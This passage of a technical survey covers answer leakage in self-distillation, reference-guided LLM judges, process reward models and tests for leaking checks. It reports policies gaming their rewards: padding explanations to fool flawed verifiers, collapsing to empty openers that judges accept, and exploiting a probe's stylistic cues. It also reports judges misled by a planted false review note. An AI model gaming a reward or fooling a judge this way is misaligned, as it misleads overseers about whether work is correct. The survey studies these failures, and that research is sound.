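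Their argument compares the best possible policy under two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so a solution that was three times as common as another stays three times as common. In self-distillation, let P₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to a solution y, and P₀(y | d) the probability it gives to y after reading a correct attempt d. The best policy, P*, then satisfies

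$$P^{*}(y)\propto P_0(y)\,e^{S(y)/(1+\beta)},\qquad S(y)=\operatorname{mean}_d\,\log\frac{P_0(y\mid d)}{P_0(y)}$$

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. S(y) is large if reading the attempts makes y more probable on average, which usually means that y resembles them.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Three-quarters of its correct attempts use algebra. If reading a correct attempt doubles the probability of the method it uses and halves that of the other, the log change in probability, averaged over correct attempts, is +0.35 for algebra and −0.35 for geometry. Without a penalty, the ratio of algebra to geometry rises from 3 to 6. If the trainer also updates the teacher, the next round starts from a model that favors algebra even more.

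Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which several routes lead to a target, each through one category, such as birds or fruits. Qwen3-1.7B learned to find a route on its first try, but it solved few additional puzzles with further tries. It failed completely on a version where some routes were missing a link, because it had learned only the easy routes.

For science questions, Robert and Qader report from the same work that self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single try from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of questions it solved within 16 tries from 83.6% to 78.5%. These experiments compared self-distillation with GRPO, so the 71.9% and 83.6% may come from a GRPO-trained model rather than the untrained one. Either way, self-distillation helps a user who needs one answer less than it hurts one who can generate 16 and check them. A developer who tracked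 only average accuracy would miss the loss, as would one who tracked the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which was higher in the self-distilled model than in the GRPO-trained one.

### Training with the wrong solution

Adding a solution to the teacher's prompt reveals the answer, makes the prompt longer, and usually adds instructions. Any of these changes can alter the teacher's predictions. Many trainers also let the teacher use thinking mode while the student responds directly, as in the original OPSD. The student can then learn from the teacher's thinking mode even if neither sees a solution.

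Li and colleagues measured this effect in three Qwen3 models trained with thinking mode off and tested with it on. Average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher used thinking mode and saw the solution. It rose to 55.4% when the teacher used thinking mode but didn't see the solution, so about 70% of the gain was possible without it.

They then put teacher and student in the same mode and compared a real solution with the answer alone and with a solution to an unrelated problem. Zhang and colleagues made similar comparisons with a thinking teacher and a student that responded directly in training. The table shows changes in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points. Li and colleagues' figures are averages over five models, with training attempts of up to 256 or 1,024 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' figures are for Qwen3-1.7B.

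| What the teacher reads besides the problem | Li and colleagues, 256 tokens | Li and colleagues, 1,024 tokens | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 by design | 0 by design | +1.8 |
| The correct answer | −3.7 | −5.0 | +2.4 |
| Another problem's answer | Not tested | Not tested | +1.7 |
| The correct solution | +0.9 | −1.0 | +3.1 |
| Another problem's solution | −0.7 | −1.0 | +1.6 |

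The zeros follow without an experiment, because a teacher and student with the same weights, mode and prompt make identical predictions. Any change in those two columns must come from the added text. With longer attempts, an irrelevant solution did exactly as much harm on average as the correct one, so the harm needn't come from anything the solution reveals. With shorter attempts, the correct solution did 1.6 points better than the irrelevant one, so its content probably has some value.

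Li and colleagues also gave the teacher random wrong answers, which had almost the same effect as correct ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to 56.9% with wrong ones, while Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to 40.8% with wrong ones. If OLMo's drop came from learning the right answers, wrong answers should have prevented it, so the drop is a side effect of the prompt and not answer leakage in the strict sense.

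Before training, showing the teacher the correct solution moved its predictions away from the student's by a divergence of 0.108. An irrelevant solution moved them half as far, by 0.054. The answer alone moved them by only 0.016, yet it did the most harm. A trainer therefore can't judge whether a context will help or harm the student by how much it changes the teacher's predictions.

### How much the solution adds

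In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.1 points with a correct solution and 1.8 points without any extra text. The 1.3-point difference is uncertain, since it was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six contexts. The correct answer by itself added 0.6 points to the gain without a reference, which could easily be chance. Replacing the correct solution with another problem's lowered the score by about two points in a single run. So in this experiment, the content of a solution added roughly one or two points, the answer by itself added little or nothing, and the teacher's thinking mode accounted for most of the gain.

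These proportions don't hold for every model. In SmolLM3-3B, a full reasoning trace added 2.0 points after 50 training steps, but by step 100 all the students Zhang and colleagues tested had fallen below the untrained model. They also found that, with the same teacher and references, long training attempts in thinking mode turned gains into losses in both models.

Shrestha and Tessier even found cases in which training with correct solutions produced a worse student than training with irrelevant ones. When neither teacher nor student used thinking mode, Qwen3-8B scored 49.2% on AIME 2025 after training with correct solutions and 61.7% after training with solutions to other problems. On the HMMT competition, the scores were 30.6% and 42.2%. Each score comes from one training run. Before training, the model scored 19.7% on AIME and 13.1% on HMMT, but Shrestha and Tessier penalized repetition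 more strongly when they tested the trained students, so the comparison between the two students is more reliable than the apparent gain from training.

The largest disagreement is about Qwen3-4B with a thinking teacher and a student that always responds directly. Shrestha and Tessier found that students averaged 46.4% on three competitions when the teacher saw correct solutions, compared with 34.6% when it saw only the problem. Qiu and Agarwal found that students scored 15.2 points higher on five competitions after 100 steps when the teacher saw only the problem. The two studies used different training problems. Shrestha and Tessier also picked the best checkpoint from up to 300 steps, while Qiu and Agarwal compared students at a fixed step and averaged three seeds. The choice of step probably matters, because the solution gave a lead of one to two points at step 20 in Qiu and Agarwal's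 runs before the order reversed, but it seems unlikely to explain a disagreement this large.

Qiu and Agarwal also found that, on hard problems, the teacher succeeded in 41% to 64% of attempts with the solution and in less than 3% without it. It was much worse at judging a student's work. When a partial attempt contained an error, the teacher flagged it only 13% to 26% of the time, and having the solution didn't reliably help. This test asked for an explicit verdict, whereas self-distillation uses the teacher's token probabilities. The probabilities did little better, because the divergence between teacher and student was usually about as large on correct attempts as on incorrect ones.

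### Showing the teacher where the student went wrong

If the teacher can't find the student's error, another model can point it out. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), a critic reads the student's attempt, marks the correct steps, and rewrites the first faulty step in the student's own notation. The teacher reads this critique instead of the reference solution. The teacher's prompt also forbids mentioning the feedback, which should discourage references to a missing solution like those in OPSD's output.

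Robert and Qader report that this method scored 5.27 points higher than OPSD with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A reference solution changed the teacher's predictions throughout an attempt, even where the student was right, while a critique changed them mainly at the faulty steps. But QwQ-32B, a separate reasoning model, wrote the critiques, so some of the gain may come from that model's ability rather than the form of the feedback. A corrected step can also contain the final answer if the student's error was in the last line.

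### Subtracting the shortcut

Other methods still show the teacher a solution but try to remove its unwanted influence. Purified OPSD (Shen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) runs the model a second time with the solution but without the problem. If a token becomes likely even then, its probability comes from the solution's text rather than from reasoning about the problem, so the method discounts it. The method also keeps the target close to what the original model would predict from the problem alone.

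Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD with teacher and student both in thinking mode, where standard OPSD usually does harm. After 100 steps, standard OPSD had lowered the accuracy of three Qwen3 models by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while Purified OPSD had raised it by 0.7 to 1.9. With OLMo-3-7B-Think, they kept the loss the same and changed only the teacher's targets. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 58.5% with purified targets and fell to 52.4% with ordinary ones. These gains can't come from a difference in thinking mode, but they might come from the changed prompt, since Shrestha and Tessier's students improved with irrelevant solutions too.

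AR-OPD (Wenhao Zhang, 2026) combines two teachers. One, called the anchor, reads only the first half of the reasoning trace, without the answer. The other, called the oracle, reads everything. The student's target is

$$P_{\text{target}}=P_{\text{anchor}}+\lambda\,(P_{\text{oracle}}-P_{\text{anchor}}),\qquad\lambda=0.6$$

The target is a weighted average, with 60% from the oracle and 40% from the anchor. If the anchor gives the correct next token a probability of 0.50 and the oracle gives it 0.95, the target is 0.77. Robert and Qader report that using this mixed target reduced the number of shortcuts by more than 20%. A larger reduction would be surprising, since most of the target still comes from the oracle.

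Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead vary how much of the reference they show the teacher during training. In their tests, showing all of it wasn't reliably the best choice, and the teacher differed more from the student as it saw more of the reference. They added a small controller that shows the teacher less when the student is learning quickly and more when progress stalls. Robert and Qader report gains of 0.95 to 2.33 points on three sizes of Qwen3. But the controller adjusts only how much of the reasoning the teacher sees. Tian and colleagues point out that the final answer stays in the teacher's prompt throughout, so even a teacher shown very little of the reasoning can push the student toward stating the answer early.

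## Judges and learned verifiers that rely on the reference answer

A judge usually gives the trainer only a verdict, not a target for every token as a privileged teacher does. Trainers use language models as judges when a program can't compare answers reliably, for example when the answer is a paragraph. The judge's prompt contains the question, the policy's response, the reference answer and an instruction to decide whether the response agrees with the reference. The reward is 1 if the judge decides that it does and 0 otherwise. Other judges read two responses alongside the reference and choose the better one.

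The reference can distort the judge's verdict in two ways. First, the judge may reward resemblance to the reference instead of sound work. If the reference proves a statement by induction, the judge may mark down a correct proof by contradiction and favor a faulty induction with the same layout. The judge may also accept flawed work just because its final answer matches. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as a known bias called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge checks the result and ignores errors in the steps.

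Second, the reference may change how the judge interprets the response. A judge given the answer 15 may treat a vague line as a derivation of 15, much as the oracle described earlier gave credit to vague questions. The response then gets credit for something that only the reference contained.

### What judges gain from a reference

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 open-weight models choose between pairs of responses on five datasets where people had already picked the better one. With references written by GPT-4o, the judges agreed with people 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt without a reference. The instructions also mattered, since an older prompt with the same references but little guidance on using them reached only 74.0%.

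Weaker judges gained the most from the reference answer. Llama-3-8B rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. This suggests that the reference mainly supplies knowledge the judge lacks.

Another prompt asked only which response was more similar to the reference, and it reached 77.7%. Similarity to the reference therefore predicts human preferences well on ordinary responses, but it could become less predictive once a policy is trained to increase it.

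Shi and colleagues also trained two models with such judges. Each model first learned to imitate references written by DeepSeek-V3. It then wrote five responses to each instruction, judged them itself, and trained to prefer its best response over its worst. Across two benchmarks, models given the reference while judging scored 2.3 to 5.6 points higher than those judging without it.

Language models score both benchmarks, so part of the gain could come from a style that the benchmark judges also score highly. A reward that only counted words and word pairs shared with the reference gives a rough idea of how much resemblance alone can raise scores. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B scored 42.2% after imitation, 52.1% after further training on that reward, and 58.7% after training with the reference-guided judge. On AlpacaEval, the figures were 53.9%, 56.4% and 73.1%, so the judge contributed much more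 than shared wording there.

### Faulty work that looks like the reference

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a response exploits the extra material given to a judge. A model that saw the reference answer rewrote the worse response in each of 1,056 pairs, with instructions to preserve its meaning. Giving the judges the reference raised the accuracy of all six on the original pairs, by 0.6 to 4.7 points, but lowered it for all six on the rewritten pairs, by 0.2 to 4.5 points.

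Most of these losses are small compared with the effect of the rewriting itself. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 64.3% when it judged the altered pairs without a reference, and to 59.8% with one. The rewriting may also have improved some responses, in which case a judge was right to prefer them.

A second experiment used a task with a clearer right answer. The judges saw the official solutions to Olympiad problems and had to locate the first error in faulty solutions. Li and colleagues then rewrote the faulty solutions in the style of the official ones. GPT-4o-mini missed 55% of the errors it had previously located, compared with 8% in a baseline without rewriting. The other four judges missed between 27% and 40%, with baselines of 8% to 27%. Li and colleagues suggest that judges treat stock phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be" as signs of quality. The official solutions were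 correct, so an accurate reference doesn't prevent this mistake.

### Full marks for an empty response

A judge can also mark a response correct when it doesn't resemble the reference at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) noticed this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these responses correct even though it had the reference answer.

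Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such openers and punctuation marks as responses to questions from five benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 87.6% of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 53.6% of the same questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single space for 57.7% of competition problems.

The judge may be checking whether the reference answers the question and overlooking that the response doesn't. If so, removing the question from the prompt should help. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, this reduced the average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition problems. But on general reasoning questions the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict didn't reliably help, and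 it raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate on grade-school problems from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Training the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded responses, added 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong, and trained the 7B model on all of them. It then accepted each of the ten empty responses at most 2.9% of the time on every benchmark. Most of the improvement came from the graded responses, since training on them alone cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added sentences mainly lowered the worst-case rate, which was 11.5% without them.

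### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge can also give the reference too little weight. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references for factual questions with false ones and told 13 judges to grade against the reference they received. Each question came with two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. A judge that follows its instructions should accept the answer that matches the reference it was given.

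On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random answer of the same type, such as a different person's name when the answer was a person, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was plausible. The most common mistake was rejecting a candidate answer that matched the false reference. Newer and reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points, and Qwen3-30B lost at most 13.8 points in its thinking version, compared with 49.3 in its ordinary one.

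The loss almost disappeared when the false reference was the wrong answer that the judge would have given. The judges could therefore follow the instructions, but they often graded by their own answers when the reference disagreed. A more forceful instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

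These results are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues. A reference helps a judge that doesn't know the answer and has less influence on one that does. A judge that overrules the reference protects the policy when the reference is wrong, but penalizes correct answers when the fact has changed since the judge was trained. The loss was smaller for facts that change quickly, where such updates are most common.

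### Judges that hear a verdict first

An agent judge can be misled by a false statement in its prompt, even when it can run code, query a database and inspect files before it decides. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this by adding one false sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and found either that the agent had met every requirement or that it had missed some. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and scored the run 0.99. With the false sentence added, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

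Across four judges and five datasets, adding the note reversed up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. A panel of three language models classified the reversals. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the panel found that the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. The other two judges more often stopped searching early or invented evidence.

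Both Claude models reversed more verdicts on runs where they investigated longer. Difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't show that investigating longer makes a judge easier to mislead.

Unlike a reference answer, the note states a verdict on the response itself, so these percentages don't measure how often a reference would mislead an agent judge. They apply more directly to systems that show the judge an earlier grade, or a rubric that anticipates a particular failure. Warning Sonnet 4.6 that prior reviews might be unreliable cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%, although only about a third of such corrections came from better investigation.

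### Steps labeled by where they lead

Some trainers build a separate verifier that scores each step of a solution, called a *process reward model*. Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so many trainers derive them from the reference answer. Math-Shepherd, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes it, judges a step by whether the policy can continue from it to the correct final answer. With K sampled continuations, the label for step t is

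$$\hat c_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{continuation }k\text{ ends in }a^{\star}\big]$$

*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which three of five continuations reach the right answer, so the label is 0.6.

This label estimates how likely the policy is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes errors in both directions. A wrong step gets a high label if the policy notices and corrects it later, and a correct step gets a low label if the policy then makes a mistake. Lucky guesses can also inflate the label. Suppose a question has four options and a trainer accepts a step if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer. A useless step followed by random guessing would pass with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%.

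*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the same name for models that judge steps and models that predict eventual success. The labels above suit the second purpose, which a critic also needs, but they cause problems when a trainer treats the resulting predictions as judgments of the reasoning. In experiments for *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), models trained on these labels performed and generalized worse than models trained on labels from people or a language-model judge. The paper's remedy combines the continuation labels with a judge's labels and keeps only the data on which they agree.

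### When a predictor becomes the reward

A verifier that learns from right-or-wrong labels will use any feature that correlates with correctness, including style. Suppose half of a policy's attempts are correct, and 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones are tidy. A tidy attempt is then correct with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, so a verifier that recognizes only tidiness is useful for choosing among attempts. But if the trainer rewards the policy for high verifier scores, the policy can learn to write everything tidily without getting better at the task. The verifier will then give each attempt a 75% chance of being correct, when only half are.

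Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) observed a failure of this kind in a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, with an activation probe trained to recognize when Qwen2.5-0.5B had correctly combined three or four numbers to reach a target. After the model finished reasoning, the probe ranked correct attempts above wrong ones about 98% of the time. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

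When Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 points in one run and by 22 in another that started from an earlier version of the model. They found that the policy was exploiting structural and stylistic features that accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data.

They also tested whether the model used the direction that the probe reads in its internal states. Before this training, pushing the states in that direction affected accuracy about as much as pushing them in a random direction. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 8 points more than a random push did. The test before training used only 97 partial attempts, so the change is suggestive at best.

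A safer design multiplies the probe's score by the mark from an exact program. The program gave 0.1 to wrong but readable answers, so the probe couldn't raise their reward above 0.1. This prevented the collapse, but the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose using the probe as a baseline, leaving out its score for the attempt in question. That would satisfy the independence condition for critics, but they didn't test whether it helps. Both designs need an exact program, so they offer little to a trainer who has only the probe.

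### Errors that the training record can't reveal

The reward can keep rising while correctness falls. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) write p for the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q for the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 during training while q rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The average reward rises by 0.2, but the probability of a correct response falls from 0.40 to 0.35.

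In general, correctness falls while the reward rises when

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is what correctness loses as errors make up more of the accepted responses, and the right side is what it gains from the higher acceptance rate.

Moya and colleagues also proved that an observer can't tell from the training record alone whether this is happening. The verifier gives the same rewards whether the responses it wrongly accepts are rare or common, so the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients would look identical in both cases. The proof assumes that the observer has no other knowledge of what is correct, so it doesn't cover a person who reads the responses and recognizes a mistake. Moya and colleagues propose checking some accepted responses independently and using the results to correct the training.

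### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this uncertainty by using a task in which a program can score the reasons as well as the answer. Rules allow or block each of 124,416 possible requests according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The policy reads a request and explains the decision, citing the features that determined it.

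For each request, the program finds every *minimal sufficient reason*, which is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the others are, and from which no feature can be dropped. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to any such reason. Recall, R, is the share of the best-matching reason that the explanation cites. Apart from small penalties for length and for naming the wrong decision, the true score is

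$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If three features form the only reason, an explanation gets a score of 1 for citing exactly those three. If it also cites five irrelevant features, its precision is 3/8 and its score is 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model using the true score and seven flawed versions of it as rewards, and the exact program scored every attempt. The model started at 0.731 on rule sets held out from training. Two runs rewarded with the true score finished at 0.838 and 0.905. The table shows the final scores of the other runs.

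| Flawed verifier | Flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features settle the decision, and ignores extra ones | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Rewards relevant features without penalizing irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Noise | Misreads which features the explanation cites, with an error rate of 5%, 15% or 30% per feature | 0.821 at 5%, 0.678 and 0.648 at 15%, 0.641 at 30% |
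| Coarse categories | Can't tell related features apart | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a Claude Haiku model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The policy exploited both the sufficiency verifier and the recall-only verifier by citing more features. Late in training with the sufficiency verifier, one explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on the held-out rule sets reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Both verifiers failed because they didn't penalize irrelevant features, even though they calculated their scores from the complete rules and so had all the information they needed.

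The model learned very little from the outcome-only verifier, which is closest to ordinary RLVR. Nearly every attempt already named the right decision and earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 updates had no effect. Noise reduced how much the model learned but didn't lead it to pad its explanations. The last three verifiers did little harm because they usually ranked explanations in the right order, even when their scores were too high or too low. For example, the language-model judge gave the initial explanations an average score of 0.884 instead of 0.731.

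This suggests measuring, before training with a verifier, how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues call this rate the *selection error*. It was 50% for the outcome-only verifier, 21% for the sufficiency verifier and 13% for the recall-only one. Selection error alone didn't predict the damage, because verifiers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much harm for a given selection error as those that scored too harshly. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5.

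The damage from the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.218 in the original experiments but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten further runs with different software, models and settings. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. The recall-only verifier did more harm than the sufficiency verifier in the second implementation. Several other results come from single runs, and no model had more than 4 billion parameters.

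Even an exact score depends on how its designers define a good explanation. On 14 public rule sets from real software, the model that had learned to pad its explanations under the sufficiency verifier still cited nearly every feature. It tied for the lowest precision of all the models tested but had the highest F₁ (0.779), because citing almost everything happened to score well on those rules. A trainer who looked only at F₁ would have chosen the model with the least selective explanations.

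## How to test a check for answer leakage

A developer can test a check before using it, without a training run. Once the check is in use, the developer can watch the policy for shortcuts that the first tests missed.

### Hiding the question

A check leaks if someone can work out the answer from it without seeing the question. To test for this, a developer collects checks with their reference answers, trains a classifier to predict the answer from the check alone, and measures its accuracy on new checks. Leakage is likely if the classifier is more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, as the hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 were.

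The data should include questions without a check, because a missing check can also be a cue. In the earlier example, a writer added a check about dividing by zero to 60% of the equations with three solutions and 10% of those with two. A classifier that guesses three when there is a check and two otherwise is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A developer who tested only the equations with a check would miss this leak, because the best guess for all of them is three.

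People can do this test instead of a classifier. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, showed people the five options of a multiple-choice question and an explanation of the answer, but not the question. The explanations came from two crowdsourced collections, CoS-E and ECQA. Readers picked the right option for 43% of the CoS-E explanations and 78% of the ECQA ones. People also judged that 86% of ECQA explanations added useful background knowledge, compared with 30% for CoS-E. A check that fails this test may therefore still be worth giving to a grader, though not to the policy.

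Sun and colleagues also noticed that every ECQA explanation starts with the correct option and then covers the others. A model could learn to pick whichever option the explanation mentions first. Shuffling the sentences removes this cue.

A classifier that can't see the question will miss a hint such as "the answer is twice the first number", which reveals the answer to a policy that can see the question. Giving the classifier the question would expose this hint, but legitimate advice about the method would then also help the classifier.

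The result also depends on how the reader was trained. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested classifiers on only the words or sentences that people had marked as the reasons for a label. They argue that a classifier trained only on full texts scores too low because the shortened texts differ from its training data. One that also trains on shortened texts can score too high because it learns cues from which parts people chose to mark. The second kind is better for a leakage test, since the policy will also have many checks to learn from.

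### The answer-only audit

The same method can expose a faulty hallucination detector, a classifier that predicts whether a language model's answer is false or unsupported. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura audited detectors for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. These detectors use the model's internal states while it processes an answer that someone else has supplied. The audit compared three inputs: the answer alone, the question and answer, and the question, documents and answer. A detector that checks answers against the documents should do much worse without them.

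In one test set, Gemini-2.5-flash wrote the false answers using the question, the documents and the true answer. The detector did nearly as well when given only the answer to judge as when also given the question and documents. It could apparently recognize false answers by their wording, much as classifiers recognized sentences that crowd workers had written to fit a label.

The result was less extreme on *PHANTOM*, a benchmark of questions about long financial documents. With the full input, a detector's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.97. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of its gain over the baseline. If half the answers were false, the baseline would be 0.50 and the answer-only score about 0.88. The detector therefore made some use of the other inputs, but most of its gain didn't require them. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the short answers and there are no documents,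 the answer alone was much less revealing, and adding the question helped modestly but consistently.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a related fault: the prompts in four of six popular test sets contain the correct answer. They compared 22 detection methods with a baseline that measures only how many words a false answer shares with the reference. The baseline's AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They flag any detector that scores within 0.05 of the baseline.

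*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports activation probes with an AUC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions, but this is less than 0.02 above the word-matching baseline. The same kind of probe scored between 0.904 and 0.925 on TruthfulQA, well above that dataset's baseline. The baseline uses the reference answer, so it is a fair comparison only for a detector whose input also contains the reference. The answer-only test doesn't have this limitation.

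In the other two test sets, models wrote their answers freely and the baseline did no better than chance. Two trained probes still reached an AUC of about 0.91 on one of these sets, while every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on the other. Detectors can therefore detect a real signal, but a high score on a test set with leaked answers is poor evidence that they do.

A question-only test is also worth running. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that the question alone explains part of detectors' scores, presumably because models get some kinds of questions wrong more often.

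### Swapping the reference

Another test is to give the writer of a check a plausible wrong answer and have it rewrite the check under the same instructions. The policy then attempts the question with the new check. Suppose the wrong answer is 18, and the policy gives it in 5% of attempts without a check and in 40% with the new one. Sound advice about the method wouldn't favor a wrong answer, so the check must be steering the policy toward the answer its writer saw.

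The same swap can test a judge's scores. If a judge with the reference answer 15 accepts a vague line as a derivation of 15, the developer can change the reference to 18 and submit the same line. If the judge now accepts it as a derivation of 18, it is getting the answer from the reference, not the response. To test a privileged teacher, the developer can compare students trained by a teacher given right answers with students trained by one given wrong answers. In the self-distillation experiments described earlier, random wrong answers had almost the same effect as correct ones, so the harm didn't come from learning the answers.

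A writer that can produce the right answer on its own may ignore the wrong reference answer, as GPT-4o often did when it judged responses against false references. The check would then hardly change, and the developer would miss the leak.

A version of the test that takes less work gives each question a hint written for a different question. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) did this with hints from a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to help a larger model. The hint writer never saw the answers, but it was rewarded when its hints led to correct ones, so it could have learned to solve the problems itself and put the answers in its hints. The test used 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed in all 128 earlier attempts at each. The table shows how many the larger model solved when given 128 new attempts at each.

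| Hint | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| General advice, such as looking for symmetry | 22.6% |
| A hint for another problem | 23.9% |
| A hint for this problem | 39.2% |

About 15 of the 20 points gained depended on the hint matching the problem, so the change of prompt alone can't be the main cause. But this doesn't show whether the hints gave good advice or leaked answers, since both would help only with the right problem.

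### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the labels tests the testing procedure. The developer assigns the labels to examples at random, retrains the classifier and measures its accuracy again. The classifier should do no better than chance. If it does better, the procedure has a fault, such as a program copying the labels into the classifier's input.

Magata and Shimomura used this control and another that replaced the answers with hashes, presumably strings without readable wording. The results indicated that the answer-only signal came from the natural wording of the answers, not from a simple fault of this kind.

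However, a score that falls to chance doesn't rule out leakage in the check. In the natural-language inference data, shuffling would break the link between "nobody" and the contradiction label, so the classifier would fail even though the original sentences leak their labels.

### Asking a judge whether a hint states the answer

Labiad and colleagues also published a prompt for a leakage judge. The judge receives the correct answer and one hint, but not the problem. It must reply "yes" if the hint states the answer or a mathematically equivalent value or expression, and "no" if the hint contains only methods, strategies, reformulations or partial set-ups. The prompt also forbids the judge from solving the problem. A text search would work less well, because a short answer such as 2 can appear in a hint by coincidence.

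The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. Even if the larger model solved all of those problems only because of the leak, they would explain 3 of the 20 points gained. This is good evidence that the hints didn't work mainly by stating answers.

The prompt sets a narrow standard, though. One problem asks for the generating function for handing out balls to five jugglers, each of whom can take at most seven, and then for the number of ways to hand out 25 balls. A hint from the trained model describes the whole generating function, but the listed answer is 926, so the hint passes under the prompt's rules. That is reasonable here because the hint writer worked from the problem alone, but the same text copied from a reference solution would also pass.

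Developers can estimate how many leaks a judge misses by adding hints they know are leaky, such as "three dozen" when the answer is 36.

### How a restated answer inflates a score

Researchers who study written explanations have a similar problem. They often score an explanation by how much it helps a reader predict the answer, but an explanation that just repeats the answer helps the most.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. Their reader, called the simulator, is a model that predicts another model's answer. They divide the explanations into those from which the simulator can predict the answer without the question (k = 1) and the rest (k = 0). The score, LAS, is the average of the gains in the two groups:

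$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1),\qquad \text{LAS}_k=\text{accuracy}_k(x,e)-\text{accuracy}_k(x)$$

Here x is the question and e the explanation. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations restate the answer and 20 give only background facts.

| | Restates the answer | Gives background facts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of explanations | 80 | 20 |
| Right from the question alone | 40 | 10 |
| Right with the explanation | 80 | 12 |
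| Gain in accuracy | 50 points | 10 points |

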